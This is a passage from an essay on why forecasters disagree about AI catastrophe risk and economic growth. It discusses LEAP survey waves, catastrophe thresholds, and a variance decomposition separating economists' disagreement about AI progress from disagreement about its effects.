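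In June 2026, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reported much more alarming results. Its 272 specialists judged many AI risks more than 10% likely to become catastrophic. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* puts the number at 18 of the 24 kinds of risk in the study. The specialists counted more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy as a catastrophe, whereas LEAP's threshold is more than 800 million deaths at today's population. The same person could therefore give a catastrophe a 10% chance in this study and 0.3% in LEAP without contradicting themselves.

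The institute's summary of wave 9 gives only the experts' medians for the death of a tenth of humanity, so it doesn't show whether superforecasters are still much less worried about disasters on that scale. In the tournament, their median was less than a fifth of the experts'. If a gap that large remains, different expectations about AI progress can hardly explain it, because the two groups now expect such similar progress. If the gap has mostly closed, the critics could argue that superforecasters became more worried when they began to expect faster progress.

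### Linking one person's answers

The institute's summaries of waves 4, 8 and 9 compare groups but do not report whether the panelists who expect the fastest progress are also the ones who expect catastrophe. Because the same people answer successive surveys, a researcher could match each person's date for AGI in wave 8 with their probability of catastrophe in wave 9, separately for experts and superforecasters. If 231 experts answered both, a correlation near zero would rule out all but a weak relationship.

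The wave 9 answers would also allow a better test than a correlation. A researcher could compare the quarter of panelists with the highest overall risk estimates and the quarter with the lowest on their estimates of the risk if progress is rapid. If the critics' explanation is right, the two groups' estimates would be close. If they were still 50-fold apart, most of the disagreement would have to come from something else.

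LEAP repeats some questions, so researchers could also see whether people who change their minds about progress change their minds about risk. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, 15% of the panelists who answered both times raised their forecast of AI's impact by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level. If the institute asks about catastrophe again after some panelists have changed their expectations about progress, it could compare how their risk forecasts changed with how those of other panelists did. This would remove the influence of lasting differences between people, such as temperament or profession, though a single event could still change both forecasts.

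The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) collects similar forecasts from AI models every week. The models estimate how the risk would change if AI capabilities advanced faster or slower than expected. These forecasts may help people track the risk, but they can't be used to explain why human forecasters disagree about it.

### Dividing economists' disagreement

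The institute and its partners have already separated disagreement about AI progress from disagreement about its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast US economic growth and other outcomes overall and under each scenario.

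Two economists might disagree about growth because they disagree about how likely rapid progress is or because they expect different growth if it happens. The researchers illustrate this with two invented forecasters.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.76% |

To isolate the disagreement about progress, the researchers combine the two people's growth forecasts within each scenario. A's forecast for rapid progress counts four times as much as B's, because A thinks that scenario is four times as likely. The combined forecasts are 7.6% growth if progress is rapid and 2.24% if it isn't. If A and B both used these figures but kept their own probabilities, A would expect 4.38% growth and B 2.78%. The variance of those two forecasts, which is the square of half the difference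 between them, is about 0.65.

To isolate the disagreement about effects, the researchers compare the growth forecasts within each scenario. A and B are two percentage points apart if progress is rapid and 0.4 points apart if it isn't. Averaging the variances over the scenarios, with the same weights as before, gives 0.19. So beliefs about progress account for

0.65 / (0.65 + 0.19) ≈ 77%

of the disagreement between A and B.

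Among the real economists, by contrast, disagreement about progress made up 0.3% of the total variance in forecasts of 2030 growth, and disagreement about effects made up 16.1%. About 98% of the disagreement was therefore about effects. Nearly all the remaining variance came from individual economists' own uncertainty. Results were similar for forecasts of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, where disagreement about progress made up 0.2% of the variance and disagreement about effects made up 39.7%.

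AI progress accounts for so little of the disagreement partly because the economists didn't expect it to change growth much. Their median forecast for annual growth was 2.0% with slow progress, 2.6% with moderate progress and 3.3% with rapid progress. The middle half of the economists put the chance of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes the overall growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. The economists differed more about growth within the rapid scenario, where the middle half of forecasts ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%.

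The method probably understates disagreement about progress, because the researchers combined the slow and moderate scenarios. Two economists may forecast different growth only because one expects slow progress and the other moderate progress, but the calculation counts this as disagreement about effects. The middle half of economists gave slow progress a probability between 16.8% and 60%, a much wider range than for rapid progress. Multiplying that 43-point range by the 0.6-point difference in growth between slow and moderate progress gives about 0.26 points. That is twice the 0.13 points from disagreement about rapid progress, but well below the range of growth forecasts within any one scenario. The true share for progress is probably higher than 2%, but most of the disagreement is about effects.

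The scenarios also cover many abilities at once, from research to robotics, so two people who suppose "rapid" progress may imagine different AI systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think it had a limited effect, because participants' written reasons suggested broadly similar interpretations.

A comparison with LEAP supports the same conclusion. In its February 2026 wave, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% probability, twice the figure in the original survey, but the median forecast for growth in 2030 was 2.5% in both. Within the original survey, growth forecasts were also only slightly higher among economists who thought rapid progress more likely than most of their colleagues did, and the two groups' forecasts overlapped a great deal.

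Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that the disagreement over growth was "about the AI, not about the economics." He may still be right about some people outside the survey. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed people with the most extreme expectations about AI, and their scenarios may not describe progress as fast as some AI company leaders predict. Those leaders and a typical economist could disagree mostly about capability, even if that isn't the main reason economists disagree with each other.

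### From growth to extinction

The result for economists shows that people can disagree mostly about what advanced AI will do and only a little about how soon it will exist. It can't show that forecasters disagree about extinction in the same way. Economists can rely on long records of growth, and the survey displayed historical figures beside the questions. There is no comparable record of people encountering machines more capable than themselves. Some of the economists' reasons, such as slow adoption and government responses, resemble reasons the skeptics gave in 2023, but others, such as an aging population, have little to do with extinction.

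AI progress could also matter more for forecasts of extinction than for forecasts of economic growth because people expect it to have a larger effect on extinction risk. The median economist's growth forecast for 2030 was about two-thirds higher under rapid progress than under slow progress, while LEAP experts' estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were five times as high. The same disagreement about the chance of rapid progress will therefore produce a larger proportional disagreement about catastrophe than about growth.

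Variance is also a poor measure of disagreement about very small risks, because it depends on differences in percentage points. A hundredfold disagreement between 0.001% and 0.1% would barely change it, and the result would mostly reflect the forecasts of people who were worried.

The scenarios also stop at 2030. In the 2023 collaboration, the groups' median dates for AI dominance were four centuries apart. Two people with those expectations might agree completely about progress to 2030 but disagree about how fast AI would improve afterward. Researchers using this method would count that as disagreement about effects, even though it was about speed. To test the critics' claim about extinction this way, they would need scenarios covering several more decades of AI progress.
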